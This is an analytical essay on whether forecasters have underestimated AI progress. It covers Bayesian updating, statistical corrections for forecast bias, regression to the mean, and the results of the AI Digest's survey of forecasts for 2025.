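### What would count as new evidence

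Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, suggested a good test in a reply to Prieto's analysis. He asked Prieto how likely Metaculus was to underpredict progress again on a similar number of new benchmark questions, judged on those questions alone. This separates a lasting bias from a pattern noticed after looking at the data. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress so far, but would not assume that the underestimation would continue. Forecasters might have learned from their misses, as he had, or AI progress might slow down, though he would not bet on a slowdown.

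The next large group of XPT questions will be settled in 2030, but they will still test forecasts made in 2022. If those forecasters underestimated language models, many of the new results may reflect that one mistake. Forecasts from different people who already know about the earlier misses would provide more independent evidence, provided the questions were chosen in advance and every result was published. Questions about different abilities would also help, as would progress from a different technical source.

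The survey of forecasts for 2025 meets some of these conditions. Its respondents forecast a later period and were close on most of the five benchmarks. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence about superforecasters, who had expected much slower progress. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks are correlated, perhaps because all five measure one general capability. The respondents also greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. This error probably adds more independent evidence than a sixth benchmark would have, because revenue depends on customers as well as on what the models can do.

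## Do repeated revisions in one direction show bias?

The evidence so far compares forecasts with results, but people also infer bias when a forecaster keeps revising one forecast in the same direction while the question is still open. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance in January, 25% in March and 30% in June seems to be reacting too slowly. This pattern is easy to confuse with a run of benchmark forecasts that came out too low.

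But either pattern can occur without the other. A panel that makes one forecast a year and never revises it can still be ten points too low every year. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of a major earthquake this year, and lowers it month by month to zero as none occurs, has revised in one direction all year without making any mistake. Sometimes both patterns occur, as when the XPT's superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts during the tournament but still ended up too low, which became clear only once the result was known.

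### Conservation of expected evidence

The case against steady revision starts from a theorem of probability. Today's probability must equal the expected value of tomorrow's:

*p*(today) = E[*p*(tomorrow)]

The expected value is the average over everything the forecaster might learn by tomorrow, weighted by how likely each possibility is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and rationality, calls this rule conservation of expected evidence in an essay of the same name, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up, it becomes:

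P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Here P(H | E) is the probability of H after observing E. If the right-hand side is larger than the forecaster's current P(H), the forecaster expects to become more confident on average, and should be more confident now.

Some people conclude that a good forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable, like the daily changes in a share price. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who had noticed a Metaculus forecast that fell almost every day. If a share did that for twenty days, he wrote, investors would bet on further falls and the pattern would end. By the same logic, a forecaster who has moved from 20% to 30% in small steps, and can predict where further steps will lead, should move there at once. Yudkowsky has mocked forecasters who don't, describing the life of a slightly better reasoner as "watching others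 slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions".

Gregory Lewis, in *Rational predictions often update predictably* (2022), replies that the theorem only requires the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts to equal today's. A rise can be much more likely than a fall, as long as the falls are larger. In his example, a forecaster in January 2022 gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning that April's French presidential election. The next piece of news will probably favour Macron, because most of what the forecaster knows already does. Favourable news would raise the forecast to 63%, while unfavourable news, being more surprising, would lower it to 54%. If the rise is twice as likely as the fall, the average is still 60%.

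Suppose the forecaster in this example keeps receiving evidence of the same strength. There is about a 30% chance that three items in a row will be favourable, moving the forecast from 60% to 63%, 66% and then 69%. Each of these steps is the right size, though to an observer the forecaster may look slow to accept that Macron will win.

Lewis argues that repeated revisions in one direction happen on most yes-or-no questions. A forecaster at 60% who learned the answer would have a 60% chance of moving to 100% and a 40% chance of moving to 0%. Learning a little more usually moves the forecast slightly towards the eventual answer, so forecasts tend to drift towards whichever answer already looks more likely. Only a forecaster near 50% should expect rises and falls to be equally common. Yudkowsky himself makes the underlying point in his essay, which is that a high chance of weak evidence in one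 direction has to balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other.

### A deadline question

The drift is easiest to see when a question has a deadline. One reader of *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* proposed a market on whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day for ten days, will come up zero at least once. The chance at the start is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Each day without a zero leaves fewer rolls, so the correct forecast falls.

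| Days without a zero | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast | 65% | 57% | 47% | 34% | 19% | 10% | 0% |

The first roll has a 90% chance of lowering the forecast from 65.1% to 61.3% and a 10% chance of raising it to 100%. The weighted average of the two is 65.1%, so the forecast satisfies the theorem even though its next revision will probably be downwards. In about 35% of games no zero appears, and a perfect forecaster revises downwards ten days in a row.

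Suppose an observer sees five falls and updates all the way to 0%. A zero will still come up 41% of the time, so the observer's average Brier score from that point is 0.41, compared with 0.24 for someone who stays at 41%.

Many questions about AI ask whether something will happen by a deadline, such as whether a system will pass some test before 2028. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction curves* (2022) derives how such forecasts should change if the event is equally likely at every moment and no other news arrives. If a fraction *f* of the period remains, the chance that the event won't happen in that time is the original chance that it wouldn't happen, raised to the power *f*. A forecaster who began with an 80% chance that nothing would happen should be at 0.8^0.5, or 89%, halfway through. Forecasts of what will happen on a fixed date, such as who will win an election,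 don't drift in this way, because the date getting closer is not itself evidence about the outcome.

Forecasts of when something will happen also drift, moving later as time passes without it happening. If a milestone has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is about 13.5 years. After a year without it, the median wait is the same, so the median date is one year later. If a published AI timeline keeps moving earlier, the shift must have some other cause, such as news of faster progress.

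### Should a forecaster update all the way?

*Somewhat against “just update all the way”* considers someone who becomes slightly more worried about AI risk every year. Suppose this person thinks AI will cause a catastrophe unless somebody first finds a way to make it safe, and can't predict when that might happen. Each year without a solution is weak evidence for catastrophe, while a convincing solution would sharply reduce the probability. As with the die, the person expects many small increases in their estimate and perhaps one large decrease.

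The essay accepts that a full jump is sometimes right. If someone's reason for doubting that AI can become dangerous is one specific obstacle, they should drop the doubt all at once, not gradually, when that obstacle disappears. A real forecast moved in roughly this way in 2022, after DeepMind released Gato, a single model that could both handle language and play games. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) started an argument over Yudkowsky's criticism of Metaculus for reacting so strongly. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, agreed that the crowd should have moved earlier, since Gato only combined components that other researchers had already published. But David Johnston, who had forecast on the question, explained that he had mainly doubted whether anyone would bother to combine those abilities in one system. Gato removed that doubt, so he moved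 his date from 2034 to 2026.

Kokotajlo's objection works against anyone who had doubted that the components could be combined, but not against Johnston, whose doubt was about researchers' interests. Their revisions would look the same to an outsider. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* makes the more general point that people rarely share the full reasoning behind a forecast, so others can seldom tell whether it should move further.

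A commenter on the essay suggests that if a steady trend in revisions is a mistake, the mistake may be counting the same evidence more than once. This possibility is awkward for those who recommend jumping ahead, because the forecaster would already have gone too far. The commenter imagines hearing one person after another announce a new belief without learning why they hold it. Each announcement deserves some weight, but if they all rest on the same discovery, the listener can easily give them too much weight in total.

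For example, suppose a forecaster starts at 20%, and a new AI model appears that should double the odds and so raise the forecast to 33%. Before the forecaster has accounted for the model, three colleagues report in turn that they have changed their minds, all because of it. If the forecaster doubles the odds after each report, the forecast rises from 20% to 33%, 50% and then 67%. Extrapolating the trend would give 80% or more, but the forecaster should return to 33%. People who forecast AI progress risk making this error because one technical advance can raise scores on several benchmarks.

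### When steady movement is a warning

Under the theorem, a forecaster should still give at most a 1/*k* chance that their probability will ever grow to *k* times its present value. Someone at 5% should give at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 10%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%. A forecaster who gives 5% today but feels sure that next year's models will lead them to go above 10% is being inconsistent, and should raise the estimate now.

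A forecaster can also check whether expected news caused the change. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that AI will pass a difficult engineering exam next year, and a 10% chance that AI will be able to do most engineering work by 2035. AI passes the exam, and the second forecast jumps to 30%. Even if a failed exam would have reduced that forecast to zero, the average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, would be 24%, when it should equal the original 10%. To be consistent with the original forecast, the new one could be at most 12.5%.

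One of the two numbers is therefore wrong, but the theorem doesn't show which. The forecaster may have given 10% without seriously imagining an AI that could pass the exam, in which case 30% may be the better number. Or the forecaster may have been too impressed by seeing the system at work. A forecaster can avoid some of this by deciding in advance what the second forecast would be after a pass and after a fail. The average of those two forecasts, weighted by how likely each result is, is the number to use today. But if the old forecast now looks plainly mistaken, it is better to replace it than to hold the new one down for consistency.

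Repeated rises from 5% are more suspicious than repeated rises from 60% because, by Lewis's argument, someone who thinks an event unlikely should usually expect to become more doubtful as evidence comes in. Events that can happen only after several hurdles are cleared are an exception. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a politician who will win an election only by avoiding a gaffe until polling day. With three weeks left and an even chance of a gaffe each week, the chance of winning is 12.5%. Each week without a gaffe doubles it, to 25%, 50% and finally 100%. Someone who thinks that advanced AI will probably arrive, but that a disaster from it is unlikely, can likewise expect to become somewhat more worried as advanced AI approaches. The limit on this increase is the same as in the exam example.

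### What the revisions of real forecasters look like

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested about 1,000 yes-or-no questions by comparing each day's change in the crowd forecast with the next day's. If the crowd were slow to update, a rise would tend to follow a rise. On most questions, the forecast instead slightly reversed itself, probably because of noise when few people had answered. The questions with the most forecasters had a correlation of perhaps 0.1 between one day's change and the next, which disappeared over two days. This is good evidence against a lag of a few days, but much weaker evidence on whether a crowd can take several years to accept a change in the pace of AI.

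A crowd forecast can also lag even when no individual forecaster does. Alexander suggested that the fall he saw might come from averaging new predictions with old ones that people had not updated. Metaculus gives recent predictions more weight, but this may not fully solve the problem.

Augenblick and Rabin instead square each change in a probability and add up the squares. For a rational forecaster who starts at probability *p* and follows a question until it is settled, this sum should average *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.25 when starting from 50%. A forecast that climbs from 50% to 100% in ten equal steps has a sum of 0.025, a tenth of that.

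One such climb doesn't show bias, because a process like the politician's election can produce it about half the time. Many slow climbs together can show bias, because they contain far too little movement. By Augenblick and Rabin's bounds, the sums for 200 independent forecasts starting at 50% should total between 14.6 and 85.4 with 95% probability, but 200 slow climbs would total only 5. With 20 forecasts, their method sets no lower limit. It also can't test a single expected quantity with no fixed range, such as an expected arrival date, because any path could come from some rational process. Published timelines usually give medians, which don't have to satisfy the conservation rule.

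When they applied the method to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found that forecasts moved, on average, 20% more than they should have. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone forecasting AI progress could therefore overreact to a stream of minor model releases and underreact to a result like Minerva's. Either error can make a forecast rise steadily, but the two errors call for opposite corrections.

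### Being ahead of the crowd

Lewis uses an example with ten questions to show that a crowd's move towards a forecaster's view is poor evidence of the forecaster's skill. People who expected fast AI progress often point out that the crowd has since moved towards them. In the example, a well-calibrated crowd gives each of ten events a 90% chance, while an overconfident forecaster who knows no more than the crowd gives each one 99%. Nine of the events happen. On those nine questions, the crowd's forecast rises to meet the forecaster's, so the forecaster appears to have seen the answer first.

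| | Crowd (90%) | Overconfident forecaster (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which this forecast was closer | 1 | 9 |
| Squared error when the event happens | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Squared error when it doesn't | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Brier score over ten questions | 0.090 | 0.098 |

Lower scores are better, so the crowd beats the forecaster. Lewis's figures, 0.180 and 0.196, are twice as large because his version of the score counts both possible answers. Compared with the crowd, the forecaster scores about 0.01 better on each of nine questions and 0.17 worse on the tenth. If only three questions have been settled, there is a 73% chance that all three turned out as the forecaster expected and that overconfidence has not yet hurt the forecaster's score.

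The dispute over Gato had the same weakness. Yudkowsky had watched Metaculus move towards his view, but he had not published probabilities that anyone could score. In Jotto999's thread, Zack M. Davis brought up a prediction by the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky about AI. Hanson had predicted that AI would be able to use CYC, a hand-built database of common knowledge, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Davis thought large language models had fairly clearly refuted this, but he warned that deciding afterwards whose worldview was "less surprised" is too subjective to count as a forecasting record.

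Scores over many resolved questions can show whether a forecaster is biased, which the path of a forecast cannot. Lewis recommends checking the calibration of both first forecasts and later revisions. If first forecasts are well calibrated but later ones are increasingly underconfident, the forecaster is probably updating too slowly. If results keep landing above the forecasts' medians, the forecasts are too low, whether they moved smoothly or abruptly.

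The number of questions needed to detect a forecasting fault depends on the fault. Three failures among thirty forecasts of 99% would be strong evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated forecaster would have that many only about 0.3% of the time. Showing that the crowd in Lewis's example has a reliably better Brier score would take about 180 independent questions, far more than the early AI record contains.

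## How large a correction can past errors support?

If a panel's forecasts of AI benchmark scores have been ten points too low on average, that doesn't justify raising its next forecast by ten points, even if we are satisfied that the panel is biased. Part of the past error was luck, which may not recur, and the panel or the subject may have changed since. Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, with much longer records than AI forecasters have, and often find that a partial correction works better than a full one.

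### Estimating the correction

The simplest correction adds the average past error to each new forecast. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, also allow for errors that depend on how high the forecast was. Their method fits a straight line through past forecasts and outcomes:

outcome = *a* + *b* × forecast + residual

The corrected forecast is *a* + *b* × the original forecast. Suppose a panel predicted scores of 20%, 40% and 60%, and the actual scores were 35%, 50% and 65%. The predictions were too low by 10 points on average, but adding 10 to each would leave the lowest one 5 points too low and the highest 5 points too high. A line with *a* = 20 and *b* = 0.75 fits all three results. It would leave a new forecast of 80% unchanged, while adding the average error would raise it to 90%.

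If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the forecasts need no correction. *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts* (Holden and Peel, 1990) shows that forecasts can also be unbiased with other values of *a* and *b*. For example, low forecasts may be too low and high ones too high by amounts that cancel out.

The method also shows the most a correction could achieve. It splits the average squared error into a part due to the average error, a part due to the slope of the line, and a residual that no straight-line correction can remove. Mincer and Zarnowitz applied it to business forecasts for 1953–63. One group's forecasts of American consumer spending were $8.8 billion too low on average, and the two correctable parts made up 88% of the squared error. Those parts made up only 5% of the squared error in the same group's forecasts of industrial production.

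Nobody could have made those corrections in 1953, because the line depends on results up to 1963. Mincer and Zarnowitz expect a correction to improve future forecasts only if both the process behind the outcomes and the forecasting method stay basically the same. Either condition may fail for AI, because the technology has changed quickly and forecasters have read about their earlier misses.

Fitting a slope also takes more data than the AI record offers. A line through two points always fits perfectly, and a third point tests it only slightly. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, compared the two corrections on 23 American economic and financial series, using only the data available when each forecast was made. Correcting with a fitted line did worse than correcting by the average past error on 16 of them.

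### When corrections have improved forecasts

Corrections work best when the bias lasts. In Eva and Winkler's tests, adding the average past error improved the forecasts for all eight interest rates and cut the squared error by 29% for ten-year government bonds. Interest rates had fallen for decades, and forecasters had kept underestimating the fall. But the same correction made forecasts worse for 11 of the 12 other economic variables, including one measure of inflation, whose squared error rose by 42%.

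A correction for past errors can come too late, as happened with inflation forecasts. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) found that American forecasters had strongly tended to underestimate inflation since 1968. But according to *An Evaluation of Inflation Forecasts from Surveys Using Real-Time Data* (2006), using errors from the late 1970s and early 1980s to adjust later forecasts would have made them substantially less accurate. The published version, Croushore (2010), explains that forecasters made runs of similar errors, but each run had nearly ended by the time anyone could identify it.

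Smaller corrections have done less damage. In *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, Croushore (2025) corrected forecasts of company profits as a share of the economy by their average error over the previous five or ten years. The full correction made typical errors more than 30% larger, and half the correction made them about 10% larger. Another version of the paper reports 12 such comparisons for inflation forecasts. Halving the correction gave more accurate forecasts than applying it in full in all 12, but the best result was only 6% more accurate than the original forecasts, a difference that could have been chance.

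In *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, Liu and Vasnev (2026) corrected forecasts by adding back part of the latest error instead of a long-run average error. They used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey that Diebold and colleagues also studied. The table shows the change in typical error for forecasts one quarter ahead, excluding the pandemic years.

| Variable | Adding half the last error | Adding all of it |
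|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −14% | −1% |
| Economic growth | −15% | −2% |
| Industrial production | −15% | −3% |
| Consumer prices | 0% | +23% |

Most of these gains depended on recent information. For forecasts four quarters ahead, the best fixed correction reduced errors by only 1–3%. The gains in the table also depend on forecasters knowing the latest quarter's result, which the government has not yet published when they answer the survey. When Liu and Vasnev used only published results, the gain was at most 1%. AI forecasts often look a year or more ahead, so their errors are also old by the time anyone can use them.

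Most of this evidence comes from economic surveys, but experiments on individual judgement give similar results. In *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* (1997), 100 people extended data series by judgement. Correcting their forecasts with a fitted line seriously harmed accuracy on some series, partly because it corrected biases that had disappeared. A version that gave recent errors more weight never made the forecasts significantly worse. In *Statistical correction of judgmental point forecasts and decisions*, Goodwin (1996) also found that correction could substantially improve a manufacturer's monthly decisions, where the same people make the same judgement repeatedly.

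*Debiasing forecasts* (2003) advises correcting for bias without waiting for a statistical test to confirm it. It found that always correcting works better, at least when the test's assumptions hold. Croushore's inflation forecasts, however, usually did better when he corrected them only after a test had found bias. The results probably differ because of how stable the bias is, since waiting for a test misses useful corrections if the bias is constant but avoids some harmful ones if it comes and goes.

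### Points, log-odds and ratios

Adding the average past error in percentage points to a new forecast doesn't work near a benchmark's maximum score. Adding ten points to a forecast of 95% gives an impossible 105%. A rise from 85% to 95% requires eliminating two-thirds of the remaining mistakes, while a rise from 45% to 55% requires eliminating less than a fifth.

Log-odds are a better scale for this. The log-odds of a score *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. Adding 1 to the log-odds turns 10% into 23%, 50% into 73% and 90% into 96%. On multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns some marks, it makes sense to rescale scores first so that guessing counts as zero.

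The Hypermind contest's four forecasts for 2022 were too low by an average of 0.58 in log-odds. As a small trial, the table applies a correction of that size to the contest's forecasts for 2023, without rescaling for guesses.

| June 2023 | Original forecast | Half correction | Full correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.1% | 70.5% | 76.2% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 72.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% | 86.4% |

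Both corrections cut the average miss from nearly 10 points to about 5. The half correction did better on MATH, and the full one did better on MMLU. Using log-odds keeps forecasts between 0% and 100%, but a correction can still rely too heavily on one surprise. Correcting MATH by its own error from 2022 would have given 92.5%, which is 23 points too high.

The scale must also mean the same thing in both years. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) audited the data behind AI forecasts and found that new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the old scale. An error measured on an easier version is of little use for estimating how much to correct a forecast on a harder one.

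Log-odds also suit the probabilities of yes-or-no events. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, discusses Platt scaling, which fits a straight line to the log-odds of past forecasts. The report connects this method to extremizing, which moves probabilities away from 50% because combined forecasts are often too close to it. Extremizing would be the wrong remedy for underestimated AI milestones, since multiplying the log-odds by 1.5 would have lowered the XPT experts' 8.6% for Olympiad gold to about 3%.

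A ratio is the best way to correct a forecast waiting time, measured from the day of the forecast. If events that a panel expected in eight years have taken four, subtracting four years from a new three-year forecast gives a date in the past, while halving it gives a year and a half. After the surprise on the MATH benchmark in 2022, Lifland thought Olympiad gold was about 11 years away. It took three, a ratio of about 0.27.

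Ratios of actual to predicted time should be averaged on a log scale. If one milestone takes half the predicted time and another takes twice as long as predicted, the plain average of the ratios is 1.25, as if milestones tended to arrive late. The logs of the two ratios are −0.69 and +0.69, which average to zero.

### How much of the measured bias to keep

Forecasters can use shrinkage to choose the size of a partial correction, instead of always correcting for half the measured bias. Shrinkage moves the measured bias towards a prior value, the bias we would have expected before seeing the record.

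Suppose a forecaster's milestones have arrived in half the predicted time on average, a mean log error of −0.69. Individual errors vary around the forecaster's true bias with a standard deviation of 0.8. The record is worth three independent observations, roughly the number of independent surprises in the early AI record. Before seeing it, we would have expected no bias, with a standard deviation of 0.5, which implies about a two-thirds chance that such a forecaster's milestones typically arrive in 0.6 to 1.65 times the predicted wait.

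If both distributions are bell-shaped on the log scale, the share of the measured bias to keep is:

share = prior spread² / (prior spread² + error spread² / *n*) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.64 / 3) = 0.54

The corrected bias is 0.54 × −0.69, or −0.37, which means multiplying waiting times by 0.69. An eight-year forecast becomes about 5.5 years, compared with four years under a full correction.

The size of the correction is sensitive to the prior and the number of observations. Each cell below gives the corrected eight-year forecast, with the share of the measured bias in brackets.

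| Prior spread of bias | 1 observation | 3 observations | 10 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.5 years (9%) | 6.8 years (23%) | 5.7 years (49%) |
| 0.5 | 6.6 years (28%) | 5.5 years (54%) | 4.6 years (80%) |
| 1.0 | 5.2 years (61%) | 4.5 years (82%) | 4.2 years (94%) |

Counting ten related misses as independent would move the forecast from 5.5 years to 4.6 without any new information. The prior matters even more. Two people can read the same three observations correctly and still disagree, because one who thinks large biases are rare gets 6.8 years and one who thinks they are common gets 4.5.

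Other inputs are uncertain too. An error spread of 1.2 instead of 0.8 would give 6.3 years, and three observations are too few to distinguish the two values. Someone who thinks people usually expect new technology too soon might centre the prior on a bias of +0.2 instead of zero, which gives 6 years. The measured bias of −0.69 must also account for milestones that haven't arrived yet. And using a single ratio assumes that all kinds of milestone share the same bias.

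The 54% in this example happens to be close to the half corrections that worked in economics. With fewer observations or a more sceptical prior, the record would support a much smaller correction.

### What regression to the mean predicts

Cases selected for extreme results tend to be less extreme when measured again, because extreme results usually involve more luck than typical ones. This tendency, called regression to the mean, doesn't support some people's argument that forecasters are due to overestimate AI progress after so many underestimates.

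Suppose forecasters answer 100 benchmark questions with a constant bias that makes their forecasts 5 points too low, plus independent random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. Their ten largest underestimates will average about 31 points. If they then answer new questions about those ten benchmarks, their forecasts will be only about 5 points too low on average, because the bias persists but the random error averages out. With no bias, the new errors would average zero. The forecasters would overestimate on average only if something else changed, such as their overcorrecting or AI progress slowing.

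Someone who had heard of only the ten worst misses might add 31 points to the next forecasts and make them 26 points too high on average. Accounts of AI forecasting can lead readers to make a milder version of this mistake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes Steinhardt's contest as covering two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, although it covered four. The average error in 2022 was 24 points on those two and 11.6 points on all four. A year later, Hypermind's error on MATH had shrunk from 37.6 points to 5.5 in the same direction, but its error on MMLU had grown from 10.4 to 13.9. Regression to the mean describes averages over many cases, so the error on a single benchmark can easily grow.

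The same reasoning applies to forecasters chosen for past success. Imagine 100 people who each answer five independent yes-or-no questions about AI. Twenty are skilled and answer correctly 70% of the time, and the other 80 are guessing. About six people will get all five right, of whom three or four are skilled and two or three are guessers. On the next question, these six will be right about 61% of the time. They still deserve more weight than the average participant, who is right 54% of the time, but their perfect records greatly overstate the difference.

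If we pick out the people who correctly forecast fast AI progress in 2021, we should expect them to remain somewhat better than average but not to repeat their success in full. Shrinkage would put the new forecast between theirs and the crowd's, and closer to theirs if they had also been right on several unrelated questions.

### Correcting for the same lesson twice

These calculations assume that the forecaster has not already adjusted for the misses. Suppose the person behind the eight-year forecast first estimated 12 years, then read about the early arrivals and cut the estimate to eight. Our correction would turn 12 years into 8.3, so the published forecast needs no further change. Applying the correction to the eight-year forecast would give 5.5 years and count the same evidence twice.

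The error can build up as a forecast passes between people. If the forecaster, the survey organiser and a policymaker each multiply a 12-year forecast by 0.69 without telling the others, it becomes 3.9 years.

A further correction can still be right, as it would have been for the Hypermind crowd in 2023. The best evidence for its size comes from errors in forecasts made after the forecasters knew their record, because those errors measure whatever bias remains. There is less of this evidence, so the correction should shrink further toward zero.

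Forecasters could avoid much of the guesswork by publishing their estimates both before and after adjusting for past errors. If they don't, a reader can apply part of the correction. If the forecaster is equally likely to have made the whole adjustment or none of it, averaging the two cases on the log scale gives half the correction, which shortens eight years to 6.6.

### When to widen instead of shifting

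The shrinkage example gives a new width as well as a new median. After three observations, our estimate of the forecaster's bias still has a spread of 0.34, and the ordinary error has a spread of 0.8. The squares of these spreads add, so the total spread is 0.87. The table compares the resulting forecast with the original and with one that keeps the original median but widens the range enough to match the size of the past errors.

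| Response | Median | Two-thirds range |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 8 years | 3.6–18 years |
| Shift and widen slightly | 5.5 years | 2.3–13 years |
| Widen only | 8 years | 2.8–23 years |

Widening a forecast without shifting it raises the probability of a wait of more than 20 years, which a record of milestones arriving early does not support. Shifting the forecast earlier is better, provided the bias seems likely to last.

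If three milestones had instead taken a quarter of the predicted time, exactly the predicted time, and four times as long, the average log error would be zero. The median should then stay at 8 years, but a two-thirds range should run from about 2 to 32 years.

Widening the forecast range is also safer than shifting the forecast when the direction of the bias may change. Ericsson's *Testing for and Estimating Arbitrarily Time-varying Forecast Bias* examines U.S. government forecasts of federal debt from 1984 to 2012. Standard tests typically detected no bias, but a more flexible method detected large biases that varied over time, especially at turning points in the economy. In Liu and Vasnev's simulations, adding back half the last error reduced squared errors by 45% after errors had become more persistent, but increased them by 11% after errors had become less persistent. Forecasters who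 can't tell which way persistence will change therefore have good reason to make a smaller shift and give a wider range.

Forecasters can also widen a range on one side only. Before Minerva, someone forecasting MATH scores could have kept a low median and raised the 90th percentile a lot. Moving the whole forecast up would have made the median too high if nothing changed and too low if scores jumped.

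## Do the newest forecasts still underestimate progress?

Forecasts made since late 2024 are a good test of whether forecasters have already corrected for their earlier underestimates, because by then anyone who followed AI had seen it progress faster than expected. The largest sets come from the AI Digest's survey for 2025 and from LEAP. The survey's respondents came close on most benchmarks, but LEAP's panel has been too low on the few capability forecasts that can be checked so far.

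### The AI Digest's survey for 2025

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents, whom Epoch AI describes as fairly junior. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Three-quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every human task would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Most respondents came to the survey through the AI Digest's own channels, so they already followed AI.

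| Question (end of 2025) | Level given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI companies' annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

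RE-Bench has seven machine learning research problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. OSWorld tests simple computer use, and FrontierMath contains very hard math problems whose answers a computer can check.

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecasts were 6.6 points too low on average. In log-odds, the average miss was 0.27, less than half the 0.58 in the Hypermind contest in 2022. Most of the remaining underestimation came from Cybench, and part of the Cybench miss came from bad information. The organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, but they had overlooked a US government test in which OpenAI's o1 had already scored 45% (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points, which from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved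 the error.

The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high afterwards. The early forecasts for the end of 2025 were out of date before that year began. Pooling the forecasts from before and after the announcement gave 40%, which happened to be right. About a third of the respondents on the survey's leaderboard had forecast before o3, and with a different mix the pooled forecast would have missed.

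So AI still surprised the respondents in December, and they then overreacted slightly. Epoch AI's analyst also overreacted in May 2025, when he expected FrontierMath scores to easily pass 50% by the end of the year. He thinks he read too much into o3.

The intervals were much better than Hypermind's. Roughly four in ten of those who answered a benchmark question also gave a usable 80% interval, and on average 81% of these intervals contained the result. The share ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. (The OSWorld figure may predate a late revision of the result from 66.3% to 72.6%.) All the respondents were forecasting the same five outcomes, which are too few to establish that people are well calibrated. But the results don't suggest that this group should have widened its benchmark intervals.

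### Why the same people missed revenue

The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's revenue multiplied by 12) was almost twice the median forecast. Only 58% of forecasters' 80% intervals contained the actual figure.

One possible explanation is that people confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, which would be much lower. Epoch AI doubts this. Of 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue and only two clearly meant the yearly total. Most people also seem to have multiplied the starting figure by a growth rate, which gives the same answer under either reading.

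The starting figure was a bigger problem. The $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. Measured as a ratio, about half of the miss came from the out-of-date figure. The other half is a real underestimate of growth, since revenue grew 4.8 times.

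The respondents expected rapid technical progress but were too cautious about sales. Knowing how fast benchmark scores rise isn't enough to predict how much customers will pay, and the respondents had much less data on revenue to extrapolate from. Many followers of AI also believed that models were improving faster on tests than in usefulness, which would favour high benchmark forecasts and modest revenue forecasts. The group overestimated the rise in public concern. It expected the share of Americans who named technology as the country's main problem to rise about fivefold, but the share rose by about half.

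The respondents also doubted that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high". Many argued that models would struggle to devise truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right about that. But a model could also earn the rating by giving useful help to people with basic training, which they did not expect. The forecast counts as a miss partly because of a judgement by the organisers. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues planned to leave the question unresolved because OpenAI had replaced its rating system, but the final results count it as a yes.

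### Forecasters who expected even more

In the survey, the people who forecast the fastest progress did not do best, as they should have if underestimation were still general. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 did slightly worse at forecasting the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. Staff of the AI Futures Project, which published the fast-moving AI 2027 scenario, placed 10th, 16th and 41st on the leaderboard. Relative to other respondents, they did best on Cybench, and their worst results came from expecting too much progress on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

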